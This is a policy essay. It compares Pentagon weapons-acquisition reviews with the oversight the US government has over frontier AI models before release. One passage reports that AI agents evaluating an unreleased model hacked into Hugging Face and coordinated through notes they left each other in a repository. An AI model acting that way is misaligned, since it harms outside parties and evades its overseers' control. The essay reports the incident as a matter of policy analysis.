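The estimated cost of SBIRS rose from $4.4 billion to $12.2 billion in fiscal 2009 dollars, according to GAO's *Space Acquisitions*, even though DoD had cut one satellite and put off some of the requirements. The policy does not explain the whole increase, because SBIRS also had immature technology and trouble fitting its parts together. Initial cost estimates for space programs of that period were also unrealistically low, partly because contractors bid whatever price they thought would win.

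DoD has since abandoned the policy, but space programs still do not always collect basic data. The Space Development Agency is buying a large network of missile-tracking satellites. GAO wants the agency to require cost and software reports from its contractors and to keep a single schedule for their work and the government's, according to Breaking Defense's *SDA must be more realistic about real risks* (2026). The Pentagon agreed with five of GAO's recommendations and partly agreed with another.

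### The information stops on the way up: the A-12

The Navy had plenty of information about the A-12, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers. According to GAO's *Naval Aviation*, the Navy paid $1.33 billion for six design and management reviews, and the contractors, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, submitted data in response to more than 2,700 requirements. Their 1988 development contract had a ceiling price of about $4.8 billion and called for a first flight in June 1990.

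Most of the dates below come from the DoD Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). The accounts of conversations in April 1990 come from *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) by Wayne Abba, who was DoD's senior analyst of contract performance when they took place.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff warn of overruns and delays in a draft budget document |
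| December 1989 | The secretary of defense orders a review of four aircraft programs, including the A-12 |
| January 5, 1990 | The program manager assures the reviewers that the cost will stay under the ceiling |
| Late March | Pentagon cost analysts see the A-12 data for the first time and estimate that the contract will exceed its ceiling by $1 billion and run at least a year late |
| April 4 | The analysts' estimate reaches John Betti, the under secretary for acquisition |
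| April 13 | General Dynamics tells Betti that the excess could be $100 million to $300 million; McDonnell Douglas expects none |
| April 26 | The secretary announces that the program will continue, with 620 aircraft instead of 858 |
| May 31 | The Navy orders the first six production aircraft for $1.2 billion |
| June 1 | The contractors tell the Navy that the first flight will be late, that they cannot absorb the overrun, and that the aircraft will not meet some specifications |

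The Navy had also accepted one phase of the critical design review in December 1989 even though the contractors' work was incomplete, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1992).

After the contractors' admission, the secretary of the Navy ordered an inquiry under Chester Paul Beach, one of the Navy's senior lawyers. Beach concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if people had used them properly. Both contractors had excellent systems for tracking cost and schedule, and analysts read the trends correctly, but managers did not rely on their reports. One admiral suppressed the cost figures so they would not distract a senior Navy official from approving the next step.

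Secrecy made the suppression easier. The A-12 was a *special access program*, so very few people were cleared to see its documents. Abba's office routinely checked the cost data on large contracts for Pentagon leaders, but could not see the A-12's until March 26, 1990. The first analyst to gain access promptly called the contract a disaster. According to Aviation Week (1990), a routine performance report also never went to Navy headquarters, because the software that produced it ran on a computer in a building without the right clearance.

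The billion-dollar estimate reached Betti three weeks before the secretary's announcement. It came from the cost office run by Gary Christle, whom Betti considered "very knowledgeable" but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. Betti relied instead on assurances from the Navy and the companies. The inspector general concluded that he should have made them show where Christle's analysis was wrong, but Beach's team thought he had acted appropriately. Abba, who worked for Christle and admired Betti, was dismayed by the inspector general's finding but accepts that Betti had every chance to act.

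The inspector general has the better argument, because Betti did not need to decide which side was more experienced. When two estimates of the same contract differ by $1 billion, someone can find out why by comparing their assumptions.

Government staff in the contractors' plants missed the problem too. If a contract looks likely to exceed its ceiling, they must reduce the contractor's progress payments by applying a *loss ratio*, roughly the ceiling divided by the expected cost. They applied no ratio until September 1990, although the monthly cost reports already showed large overruns. That month they estimated the cost at $5.35 billion and applied a ratio of 90.4 percent, so the contractors received about 90 cents of each dollar otherwise due. Auditors later found that the government had overpaid by $227 million. The $5.35 billion estimate was also too low, because it assumed that the Navy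 would accept an aircraft heavier than the contract allowed.

The Navy terminated the contract on January 7, 1991, before the A-12 had flown. GAO reported that DoD had spent about $3 billion. By then the Navy expected development to cost $7.5 billion and the contractors expected $5.4 billion, according to GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material*. The two sides fought over the termination in court until 2014. An honest answer in April 1990 might have prevented the production order in May, but it probably could not have saved most of the $3 billion.

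Betti resigned in December 1990. The Navy forced one admiral to retire early and reassigned another admiral and the program manager, who stayed on the list for promotion to admiral.

Beach's team wanted program managers to rank their five biggest challenges and give a best case, a worst case and a best estimate for each. The agency responsible for the plant staff drafted a more useful remedy. Those staff would report to senior acquisition officials in parallel with the program manager, so a single admiral could not have kept the figures from reaching those officials.

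Abba believes the scandal made senior officials pay attention to cost data, and notes that by April 2000 the 115 largest defense contracts were only 5.5 percent over budget. But those contracts were about 60 percent complete, and overruns often grow toward the end. SBIRS was also under way by then, so the improvement did not reach every program.

### Officials know and go ahead: the Constellation frigate

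The Navy wanted its Constellation-class frigate to be low-risk, so it chose a European design that was already in service. In April 2020, it hired the Wisconsin shipbuilder Fincantieri Marinette Marine to adapt the design. The Navy planned to buy 20 ships for more than $22 billion.

In August 2022 the secretary of the Navy certified to Congress that the frigate's basic and functional design was complete, and construction began. Basic and functional design fixes the steel structure and the routes of pipes, cables and ventilation. Leading commercial shipbuilders finish it in a 3D model before construction, because moving a pipe on a screen is much cheaper than moving it in a ship. The frigate's functional design and 3D model were still incomplete in December 2023, according to GAO's *Navy Frigate* (2024).

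The program office measured progress mainly by counting documents. The contract called for 511 design documents, and the office counted each one as 50 to 75 percent complete as soon as the shipbuilder submitted it, whatever its quality. Some had no design content, and Navy engineers thought the shipbuilder had submitted those to meet contract deadlines.

By February 2024 the Navy had approved 168 of the 511 documents, or 33 percent. If the shipbuilder had submitted all the others and each document carried equal weight, the design would appear 66 percent complete with half credit for unapproved documents, or 83 percent complete with three-quarters credit.

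Officials could see that something was wrong without a better formula. The Navy's engineers had sent more than 170 critical comments on a single part of the structural design. The design was also incomplete by the Navy's own metrics when construction began, as a GAO spokesperson said in Naval Technology's *GAO USS Constellation frigate construction at a standstill*. GAO still found that the certification had satisfied the law, and Navy policy lets the official in charge choose how to measure design progress.

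Within three months of the start of construction, the Navy concluded that the shipbuilder would probably miss the April 2026 delivery date. In September 2023 the first ship was 3.6 percent complete instead of the planned 35.5 percent. Its expected weight had also grown by more than 10 percent, and the Navy considered accepting a slower ship. By April 2024 the Navy expected the ship to be delivered three years late. It had ordered four ships by then and later ordered two more.

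The Navy ended work on four of the six ships in November 2025. It plans to spend $2 billion to find other work for the shipyard and to train and keep its workers, according to GAO's July 2026 assessment. The remaining two ships are under review, and officials are considering what military capability, if any, they will provide.

The delay has explanations besides the unfinished design. In an unreleased chart, the Navy attributed much of the delay to the shipbuilder's trouble hiring and keeping experienced workers, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Botched Design Oversight of $22 Billion Frigate, GAO Report Finds*. Defense Daily's *Frigate Manager Says Design To Finish This Year* reports that Capt. Andy Gold, the program manager, said people had not understood how complex it would be to adapt the European design. A completed functional design would have revealed that complexity before construction,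 but it would not have solved the shipbuilder's staffing problem.

GAO asked the Navy to base its measure on the quality of documents. The Navy agreed, but that does not commit it to much. In 2025, GAO counted 60 shipbuilding recommendations that the Navy had not addressed, twice as many as it had fully or partly addressed.

### Early engineering on the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle

GAO's *Weapon System Requirements* (2016) examines nine programs. Those that did detailed systems engineering before their preliminary design generally stayed close to their schedules and budgets, according to Defense Daily's *Report Marks JLTV As Exemplar Program Benefiting From Upfront, Detailed Systems Engineering*. One of these successes was the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV), an armored truck. The F-35, by contrast, started development with immature technologies, a complex design and little systems engineering,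 and tried to deliver everything in one step, according to ExecutiveGov's summary of the study.

Early engineering helps because the military's main requirements seldom show how hard a weapon will be to build. GAO examined the requirements of 78 major programs and found that the high-level ones rarely grew. Programs ran into trouble after development had started, when engineers worked out the thousands of detailed requirements beneath them and realized they needed much more time and money. For the invented cruise missile, the required range stays at 1,000 kilometers, but engineers have to work through the design to find out that the fuel tank will not fit. A program that does this work before Milestone B can still shorten the range or drop the missile at little cost.

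The successful programs in the nine-program study also had modest requirements, so engineering may explain only part of their success. A truck is easier to design than a stealth fighter, and its engineers can more easily finish their analysis early. GAO found a similar pattern in nine Army programs, where those without early engineering analysis generally had problems. However, studies this small cannot separate the effect of the engineering from the effect of the weapon's difficulty.

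A more recent example shows that an independent check can correct what a contractor reports. The Army's M-SHORAD Increment 3 program is developing a missile to replace the Stinger. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* reports that the program office assessed the critical technologies itself and found some less mature than the contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, had reported. Officials were not certain why the results differed, but thought the contractors might have interpreted the maturity scale more generously. Production is due to start in fiscal 2028, so the Army still has time to change its plans.

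### GAO's knowledge points and the trouble with correlation

GAO has long judged programs by what they know at three *knowledge points*. In its 2007 assessment of 62 weapon systems, GAO put them as questions:

- Are the technologies mature when development starts?
- Is the design stable at the design review?
- Are the production processes under control when production starts?

A program that goes ahead without this knowledge is more likely to have trouble with cost, schedule and performance, according to GAO's *DOD Weapon Systems Acquisition*. Around 2020, GAO also reported that programs begun since 2010 had stayed closer to their budgets than earlier ones. Congress had tightened the milestone rules in 2009, but that may not explain the difference. GAO also observed that most cost growth comes after production starts, and many of the newer programs had not been in production for long.

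Comparisons between programs that do and do not follow a practice can mislead even when every program is the same age. The lower cost growth in programs that met GAO's drawings measure, for example, may partly reflect easier designs. A simple invented case shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that upgrades of existing weapons always overrun by 10 percent and new designs always overrun by 50 percent, and that the timing of the preliminary design review (PDR) makes no difference at all:

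| | Upgrades | New designs | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDR before development | 8 | 2 | 18% |
| PDR after development starts | 2 | 8 | 42% |

The programs with an early PDR overrun by 24 percentage points less only because most of them are upgrades. Comparing upgrades with upgrades, and new designs with new designs, would remove the difference, but DoD starts so few major programs that such groups are usually tiny. In 2017, GAO looked at just four new programs, three of which had held a PDR before development started.

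Bad measurement can also hide a real benefit. If a program such as the frigate counts as having a stable design because its contractor submitted empty documents, its later troubles make stable designs look less valuable than they are. So the true effect of a review could be smaller or larger than the comparison suggests.

The individual cases are better evidence because they show what people learned and what they did next. On the A-12, analysts found the overrun within days of seeing the data, so the data were good enough to support a better decision. But these cases overrepresent failures, because GAO and inspectors general mostly investigate programs that have gone wrong.

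### The July 2026 assessment

GAO's latest annual assessment covers 75 major programs, 23 middle-tier programs and six programs that have yet to start on a pathway. Major programs now expect to take just over 12 years from program start to a first usable capability, which matches the 149-month average estimate for the 17 programs that have set a date but not yet reached it. In June 2025, GAO put the expected time at almost 12 years, 18 months longer than a year earlier.

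The true figure is probably worse. GAO's average leaves out six programs that have no current date for a first capability, mostly because long delays have forced them to make new plans. Eight others have postponed events that must come before the first capability, such as operational testing, without officially delaying the capability by more than a year, so they have less time for the remaining work. A senior official who looks only at the final date will not see that the schedule has tightened.

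The middle tier is a rough test of what happens when programs skip the milestones. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered it with immature technologies. Eight of those 18 are still there, and seven of the eight have technologies that need more development before troops can use them. In 2025 GAO also examined seven programs that had entered the middle tier with immature technologies and since left it. None was ready for production or fielding when its middle-tier effort ended.

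Eleven programs, including the XM30, started in the middle tier without identifying any critical technologies. A program can look low-risk because nobody has listed its critical technologies.

### Do staged reviews make weapons slow?

The strongest case against staged reviews is that they encourage a program to decide everything too early, so the weapon is out of date when it arrives. GAO calls this approach *linear* development. Each review also gives people a reason to defend the original plan, because changing it means going back for approval.

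GAO makes much of this argument itself. It describes DoD programs as built to "fail slow", and prefers the *iterative* development it has seen at leading companies. Their engineers design a basic version, test it with users and let the requirements change as they learn. They aim for a *minimum viable product*, the simplest version that customers would find useful. They add more in later versions, or drop the product early if it is not worth the money.

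The officials behind the 2025 reforms put more weight on speed. That April, the president issued an executive order directing DoD to buy weapons faster and more flexibly. Under DoD's strategy that November, officials would tailor testing to each program's size and type. During rapid prototyping, they could limit technology readiness assessments to how well the parts work together. Congress then required the new portfolio executives to use iterative development and authorized them to change or end projects.

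These reformers have a good point about delay. While a new weapon is late, troops have to use an old one, and DoD has to pay to keep it working. A careful six-month review therefore harms the military in the meantime, even if it improves the design.

Going ahead without the necessary knowledge has not made programs fast. The shipbuilder started building the frigate before the design was ready, and after a year it had finished less than 4 percent of the first ship. The Navy could have spent most of that year on the design and lost very little construction progress.

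GAO's examples of programs that failed slowly include some that used the faster middle-tier route. One is the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset that adds digital images to a soldier's view. After eight years and three attempts, the Army has no usable version, and nearly 10,000 headsets are going into storage. The program avoided the traditional milestones, but the Army still spent the program's money before anyone had shown that the headset met soldiers' needs.

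Programs short of time may also cut the tests that show whether a weapon works. The Air Force reduced the planned flight tests of its Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile from seven to five. Officials told GAO that the schedule still had "effectively zero margin", and that a serious failure in flight would probably prevent the program from finishing even those five within its five-year limit.

GAO's criticism of linear development is consistent with its demand for mature technology. A company that releases products quickly saves whatever is not ready for a later version, so it has to know which technologies are ready. In July 2026 GAO recommended that fast programs either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and DoD agreed, according to GAO's summary.

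The middle-tier results do not prove that the traditional reviews are worth the time they take. Officials may choose the fast route for their most urgent and difficult needs, which would make it look worse than it is. Mature technology is also not always enough to get a program into production. The middle tier's *rapid fielding* branch is for programs that are supposed to need little further development, but only one of the four that entered through it has fully moved into production. The major programs that go through every milestone are also slow.

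The strongest evidence is for finding out whether a technology or design works before committing most of the money. The evidence for any particular meeting or document is much weaker. A program could learn more from testing a prototype with soldiers every few months than from a large design review, as long as someone can stop the next payment when a test goes badly.

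## What the US government sees of a frontier model before release

Federal officials usually get to examine a frontier AI model only when its developer has nearly finished it, and only if the developer agrees. By then the developer has settled the design, chosen the training data and spent most of the money.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

A language model consists mainly of *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. A developer sets and uses these weights in roughly five stages: planning, pretraining, later training, internal use and release. The stages overlap, since staff may start using a model before its training is finished.

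During planning, researchers decide how large the model will be and what text it will learn from. They train small models first, measure how performance improves with size, and use the trend to forecast how the large one will do. They can also estimate how much computing they will need. For each *token*, which is a word or part of a word, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight:

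> Operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1 trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens of text. Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, so the run will need about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶, operations. If the model uses only some of its weights for each token, as many do, only those count. With 50,000 chips each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run will last about 59 days. The developer therefore knows before the run starts whether the model will cross a legal threshold based on computing. Outsiders have little information for making this estimate, though a cloud provider can see how many chips the developer has reserved.

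In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and software adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely. Engineers track the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. They also regularly save a *snapshot*, a copy of the weights partway through training, which engineers call a checkpoint. They can restart from a snapshot after a hardware failure, or test it to see what the model has learned so far. Such a test can understate the danger, because a model that has only learned to continue text often fails at tasks it could do after more training.

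Later training turns the model into a usable assistant or agent. The model usually starts by learning to imitate good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The developer holds the records of what the model tried and what the grader rewarded.

Training records can explain behavior that testers can only observe in the finished model. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*. OpenAI traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, where metaphors about creatures had received high rewards. An outside tester could have noticed the goblins but would have needed the training records to find the cause.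 OpenAI itself began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause.

Developers also use unreleased models to write code or run experiments, and keep logs of what the models do. A model can harm outsiders even before release. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with security tasks and began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. The agents later used the notes to share partial exploits and divide up the work, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

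Before release, the developer runs its final safety tests and may give selected partners early access. When it releases the model, it often publishes a report on the tests, which is usually the public's first detailed account of the model. Most federal arrangements also apply to this last stage before release.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up the following:

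- A classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the designation after consulting other officials.
- A voluntary way for developers to ask whether a model "under development" meets that definition.
- Voluntary government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
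- Cooperation between the government and developers in choosing those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can fix their systems early.

The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give a model to banks on September 1 and to everyone on October 1, officials could start testing on August 2.

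Under the order, a developer may consult officials about a model it is still building, which could in principle give them some insight during pretraining. Officials would have to judge the model from a forecast or an early snapshot. The order offers access to the model itself only near the end.

The benchmark also measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not count as covered unless it was also good at cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the arrangement could miss risks if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short.

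The section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorize any mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. So on paper, the government gets insight into a model if the developer consents, but has no power to approve its development or release.

### Holding models back without a license

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The controls forced the company to withdraw the models from public use. The shutdown lasted 19 days, De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before letting them return.

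On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI launched the model broadly the next day.

These actions do not literally contradict the order's disclaimer, though the Center for American Progress considers them a stark contradiction. The disclaimer limits only what that section authorizes, and the order leaves agencies' other legal powers alone. But a developer that has just seen a competitor lose access to its own market will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. In practice the government had some approval power over both releases, and the public still doesn't know what evidence it relied on.

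### The unpublished August framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the voluntary framework was "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House planned to share details only with participating companies and not to publish the framework, three sources said in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

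Outsiders know about the framework mostly from leaks. According to Nolan's sources, it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not publish) that are state of the art and present national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies conduct the review. They reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible instead of early snapshots.

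Asking for the finished model makes some sense, because hackers would use that version and a test of an early snapshot could miss abilities that later training adds. But it also means officials learn about a problem when fixing it would be most likely to delay a launch, and they see little of how the developer made the model.

The framework may also restrict internal use. Submitted models are to stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff might lose some use of the model while officials test it. If so, the review would briefly cover internal use, which earlier proposals often missed. Developers would also have a reason to keep the review short, since their researchers may want the new model for their own work.

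*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders cannot tell how many models have gone through it. The best-known cases of early government access, GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, came before the framework. Google said on July 21 that it had shared 3.5 Flash Cyber with the government before release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

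### Outside auditors who report to the board

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. The companies promised controls to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce them.

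The companies have since agreed that by December 31, 2026, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

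An auditor with access to training records could see much more than a government tester who gets a finished model. But none of the five dated commitments involves reporting to the government, so officials may learn nothing from the audits unless a company chooses to tell them.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, has the longest-running federal access to unreleased models. That access began in 2024 under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The two older agreements now have new terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

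All five let CAISI test models before and after public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had conducted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased. The document gives no fixed number of days for testing.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then find out whether the model is able to help with a cyberattack, for example, when the ordinary version might refuse. That ability would matter if someone later found a way around the safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part.

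CAISI therefore gets a fairly deep look at a model, but late in its development. Its testers see what the model can do, and the agreements support joint research, but the announcement gives them no regular view of training runs. CAISI also cannot block a release. Soon after the June order, the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on its assessments, according to De Mooy.

### The reporting duty that ended in January 2025

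Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, officials were supposed to learn about a large training run while it was still under way or even before it began. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War era, to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The reports had to cover:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from tampering
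- who held the weights, and how the company protected them from theft
- the results of safety tests in which people try to make the model misbehave

The duty applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The invented model above, at 1.02 × 10²⁶, would have been slightly over the first threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule.

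These reports described a company's work to the government but did not let officials examine it, and the company could continue without waiting for approval. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, and no federal rule has since required companies to report their training plans.

A threshold based on computing is easy to apply in advance but measures danger poorly. De Mooy points out that better methods let developers do more with less computing, and that later training can change a model's abilities with little extra computing. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 5 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning. The total is 9.5 × 10²⁵, still under the threshold, even if the second step has made the model much better at hacking.

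### California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and counts later training toward it. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish their approach to catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on it. They must also assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries they write themselves, normally every three months. The federal government has no such report on internal use.

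New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It imposes similar publication duties and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. President Trump is trying to discourage such laws, and in a December 2025 order he asked for federal legislation that would override state AI rules, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

The EU's AI Act imposes duties earlier in development. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* once training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of learning that the model will reach it, which can be before pretraining begins. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to run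 lighter evaluations at set points during development and to send the Commission a report on the model around the time of release. But the act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so lawyers can dispute how far these duties apply during training.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several federal versions. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier models, but it was still a discussion draft in July 2026. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight under a civilian-led framework, and the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

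Trump still opposed federal legislation in late September, and Duball describes Congress as deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

### Where insight begins and ends

The table shows what each arrangement offers at each stage. The federal arrangements in the second column are all voluntary.

| Stage | Federal government now | Executive Order 14110, until January 2025 | California and the EU |
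|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | None, unless a developer asks whether its model will be covered | Reports on planned training | EU: notice that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations |
| Pretraining | None, with the same exception | Reports on current training and the security of the weights | EU: the same notice, if the developer has not yet given it |
| Later training | Tests by CAISI, if the developer shares a model at this stage | Results of safety tests | No routine reports |
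| Internal use | No regular reports; CAISI has tested some unreleased models | Results of safety tests | California: summaries of risk assessments |
| Last weeks before release | Up to 30 days of access under the August framework; tests by CAISI | No separate review | California: public report at release; EU: report from companies that signed the code |

Reinforcement learning is probably the most serious gap in what the government sees. A model may gain much of its skill at hacking during this stage, and the rewards that shape its behavior are in the developer's records. The Congressional Research Service expects companies in the federal program to face more probing questions about architecture and training data. Reviewers may therefore learn something about training after the fact, but no current arrangement gives them a right to see it as it happens.

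### The dispute over secrecy

The administration's main argument for a short, voluntary review is speed. Trump rejected an earlier draft of the June order, which had a 90-day review period, hours before the planned signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China. White House AI adviser David Sacks said the change to 30 days would let companies take part without delaying releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The shorter period avoids delays if officials can test a model while the developer finishes its own checks.

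In September, Trump also praised the companies' "self-policing" and said frontier models were so complex that outsiders would find it hard to examine them. The models are complex, but CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that government testers can learn something useful when they get access. Londono, who supports self-regulation, calls the September commitments in many ways a positive step in the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), but notes that they leave other questions open.

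Officials have said much less about why the framework itself is secret. The White House declined to comment to Axios, and Forlini found it unclear whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid outside input. There is a reasonable case for hiding the benchmark, since disclosing the exact tasks could let developers train a model to score just below the threshold and could show foreign governments which attacks worry the NSA.

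That case for secrecy does not extend to the rest of the framework. As De Mooy points out, the government has long published export-control thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could also state which kinds of hacking ability trigger a review, so developers could predict the result before a training run ends. De Mooy wants a release to go ahead by default when the review period expires. The proposal also includes written reasons for every decision, a right of appeal and annual figures on the reviews.

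Critics differ in their main concerns. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly favor one company or punish another, and cites the administration's separate court fight with Anthropic over Pentagon contracts. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, told Nolan that the "de facto licensing regime" could burden developers more than Biden's rules did. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects that a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot refuse or contest the NSA's label.

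Smaller companies' more immediate complaint is that the framework's secrecy favors the largest developers. More than 25 groups from the left and right made this argument in September when they asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, don't know whether they could submit a model. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved. The government has also published no criteria for choosing the approximately 100 organizations that already have early access to restricted models.

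The critics of secrecy have the better argument, except about the test itself. Secrecy can also keep information from people inside government who would raise questions, as it did with the Pentagon's cost analysts on the A-12 bomber. Congress could ask for the AI benchmark in a classified briefing, but publishing the number, length and outcomes of reviews would let many more people notice if officials were approving every model or taking months to review one company's.

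## Where the comparison between a weapon and an AI model holds and where it breaks

Officials have no right to watch the training of a frontier model, while defense contracts offer a ready-made way to watch work in progress. The argument for borrowing it rests on five premises:

1. The reviewer has leverage, so the developer has to cooperate.
2. There is a specification to review the work against.
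3. Reviewers can judge a design before anyone builds it.
4. The developer commits its resources in steps, and someone can stop the work between them.
5. The government can staff the reviews and keep the developer's secrets.

If all five premises hold, staged reviews should reveal trouble in a model while it is still cheap to fix, as the Pentagon intends them to for a missile. If one fails, some kinds of review might still work because they depend on it less. For example, a DCMA engineer can check whether a contractor follows its own procedures without looking at any drawings.

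### Premise one: the reviewer has leverage

The Pentagon can inspect a contractor's work because it pays for it and writes the contract. When Boeing's tanker had defects, the Air Force withheld a fifth of the price of each aircraft. Frontier developers get most of their money from investors and commercial customers, so no official has a comparable payment to withhold.

The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 portfolio of AI and autonomous systems comes to $13.4 billion, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026), but much of that is for drones and vessels. When the Pentagon buys frontier models, it wants them finished and fast. A memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026 calls for deploying vendors' latest models within 30 days of public release and makes this "a primary procurement criterion", according to *The AI Acquisition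 Nexus* (Courtney, 2026). Given that urgency, the Pentagon is unlikely to ask for a pause in training.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the limits of buying power. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defense work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

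The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

That dispute was about how the Pentagon could use a model, not about access to its training, so it is only indirect evidence. Still, a customer's strongest option is to stop buying, and Anthropic kept developing frontier models. A customer that leaves also loses access to whatever the contract allowed it to see.

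But a reviewer can get leverage without buying anything:

| Source of leverage | Who has to cooperate | What the reviewer can demand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Companies that want the contract | Whatever the contract lists | A company can turn down the business |
| Statute | Every developer the law covers | Whatever the law provides, including a pause | Congress has to pass it, and courts can limit its use |
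| Voluntary agreement | Companies that choose to join | Whatever they agree to | Either side can change its mind |

Statute is the strongest of these because it would apply even to a developer that sells nothing to the government. Export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days in June, so officials already have some legal power of this kind.

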